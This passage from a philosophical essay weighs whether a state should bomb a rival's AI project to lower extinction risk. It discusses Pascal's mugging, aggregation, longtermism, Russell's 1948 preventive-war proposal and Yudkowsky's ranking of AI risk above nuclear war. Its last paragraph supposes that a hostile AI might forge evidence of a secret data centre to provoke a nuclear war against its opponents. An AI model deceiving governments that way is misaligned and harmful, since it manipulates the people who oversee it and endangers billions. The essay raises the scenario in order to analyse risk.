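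One reply is to treat very small probabilities as zero, as people routinely do when they cross the road. In *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, a man in a pub uses research on extinction to argue that a stranger should buy him a pint, since almost any act has some minute chance of affecting humanity's whole future. His argument fails if the stranger ignores such chances. Häggström says he would ignore a risk of 10<sup>−30</sup>. At one in a million, he gives expected deaths serious weight but doesn't let them settle the question alone.

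It is hard to say how small a probability must be before one may ignore it, and small risks add up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, because AI might also save humanity from other dangers. Häggström points out that if companies accepted a 2% risk for each new model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after a few dozen releases. Likewise, if each air strike carries a 2% chance of nuclear war, 35 of them carry a chance of about 51%.

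Ignoring tiny probabilities also doesn't help with State A, because a 10% risk isn't tiny. If we count future people, A's strike still appears to save 100 trillion of them.

Another reply is that many small benefits can't always be added together to outweigh a great loss to one person. In an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a technician at a television station is trapped and receiving painful electric shocks. The staff can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks they must free him, however many millions are watching. Similarly, the attack on Germany kills every German and raises everyone else's chance of survival by one in a million. No foreigner could reasonably ask a German to die for a benefit that small, which is about what the foreigner would gain by avoiding one 250-mile drive.

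A critic will answer that if the weapon works, each victim loses a whole life, not a millionth of one. The limit on adding benefits is therefore controversial when lives are at stake on both sides. It is also a weaker objection to A's strike, because a 1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of death is a substantial benefit, though the 200 people on site would still lose far more than any other individual would gain.

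People who will never exist also probably have no claim on anyone. It would be wrong for a government to force its citizens to have children, even though doing so would create many lives. Someone can believe that extinction would be a far greater loss than eight billion deaths, because it would end everything people have built, and still deny that possible people have rights that outweigh a living person's right not to be killed.

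In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can't base their policy on this kind of longtermist argument, because it would commit them to reducing the risk of extinction even at extreme cost to people alive today. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already gives governments good reason to prevent catastrophes. Häggström has some sympathy for longtermism but now considers it "an impractical detour", since an AI that might kill everyone alive by 2030 is frightening enough. State A should also leave future generations out of its calculation, because including them can lead to recommendations like destroying Germany, and the danger to living people is enough to make the decision a serious one.

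### Russell's threat to the Soviet Union

Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, made an argument very like State A's in the late 1940s. Only the United States had atomic bombs, but Russell expected the Soviet Union to get them soon. He predicted that the two powers would then eventually fight a war that could destroy civilisation. He wanted an international authority to control atomic weapons, and the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused to join.

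Russell thought the Soviet leaders would probably give in. If they didn't, he preferred an immediate war to a worse one later. According to Global Governance Forum's *Bertrand Russell*, he said in a 1948 speech that the West would win sooner and with fewer casualties if it fought before the Soviet Union had the bomb. In a letter that year, he wrote that a war would be worth fighting even if the Soviet army overran Western Europe first.

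Scholars disagree about whether this counts as advocating preventive war. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, says that Russell publicly supported a form of it. David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, answers that Russell proposed only a conditional threat, meant to prevent a war. In a reply, Perkins largely agrees about the facts but calls the position conditional advocacy of preventive war. This seems the better description, because Russell wanted the West to fight if the Soviets refused. He admitted in a 1959 television interview that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared for the other side to call the bluff.

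The West never made the threat. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and more than 75 years later the war Russell predicted hasn't happened. He later campaigned for nuclear disarmament.

This is some evidence that he was too pessimistic. Suppose that in 1948 someone thought the chance of such a war in the coming decades was equally likely to be 90% or 20%. Decades without the war should lower her confidence in the 90% estimate from 50% to about 11%. If her two estimates had been 30% and 5%, the same decades would lower her confidence in the higher one only to about 42%. A single outcome can therefore be strong evidence against a nearly certain prediction, but it does little to distinguish a moderate risk from a small one. People can also look back on a prediction of extinction only if it didn't come true, and the Cuban missile crisis suggests that the risk wasn't negligible.

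The outcome also doesn't show what would have followed from the threat. Stalin might have accepted international control, and there would have been no nuclear arms race, or there might have been a war that killed tens of millions of people to prevent one that was never going to happen. The fairer criticism is that even in 1948 Russell had little reason to be so sure that two nuclear powers would eventually fight. We should ask A's experts for their reasons in the same way.

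Russell's plan was better than A's in one respect, because it would have offered the Soviet Union a way to avoid war, whereas A hasn't yet asked B for an inspection. If A does ask, and threatens to bomb the site if B refuses, A will be in the position that Russell recommended. A should decide before making the threat whether it would carry it out.

### Ranking AI extinction above nuclear war

In his article for *Time*, Yudkowsky asked governments to say openly that preventing extinction from AI is a higher priority than preventing "a full nuclear exchange". As a comparison of outcomes, this is hard to dispute. A nuclear war that killed 5 billion people would still leave more than 3 billion, whose descendants could rebuild. Yudkowsky doesn't need to count future generations to reach this conclusion, because extinction would kill those survivors too.

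But governments choose between policies that each carry some chance of nuclear war and some chance of extinction. If we count only people alive now, a nuclear war that is certain to kill 5 billion people is about as bad as a 60% chance of extinction. A 2% chance of that war is then about as bad as a 1.2% chance of extinction, while A's strike lowers the chance of extinction by at most 1 percentage point. So A could accept Yudkowsky's ranking and still conclude that it shouldn't attack. Someone as sure of extinction as Yudkowsky is would conclude from the same ranking that A should attack.

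Some critics doubt that threats would work anyway. One imagined China threatening to bomb Silicon Valley unless the United States dismantled OpenAI within six months. He put the chance that Washington would obey at under 1%, because American leaders would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would invite more ultimatums. They would probably hide their data centres and speed up their research, so the threat would raise the risk of nuclear war without making AI safer.

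Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he meant an alliance enforcing a widely accepted treaty, and that a small country facing such an alliance might give up its chips before anyone fired. That is plausible, but much less so for a nuclear power that has refused to sign, the case where the ranking matters most.

Critics also point out that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would be willing to spend enormous sums on safety research and to cut off a defiant country's trade, internet access and supply of chips. Governments with these options would seldom have to choose between nuclear war and extinction, and if the research succeeded, the danger from AI would be lower than it is now.

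The policy could even help a hostile AI. If such a system already existed and could survive a nuclear war, it might provoke one to weaken the people trying to stop it. It could forge evidence of a secret data centre in a nuclear-armed country and wait for the alliance to attack. Governments went to war in Iraq over weapons that didn't exist, even without an AI forging evidence, so an alliance that adopted Yudkowsky's ranking would need much better evidence than they had.
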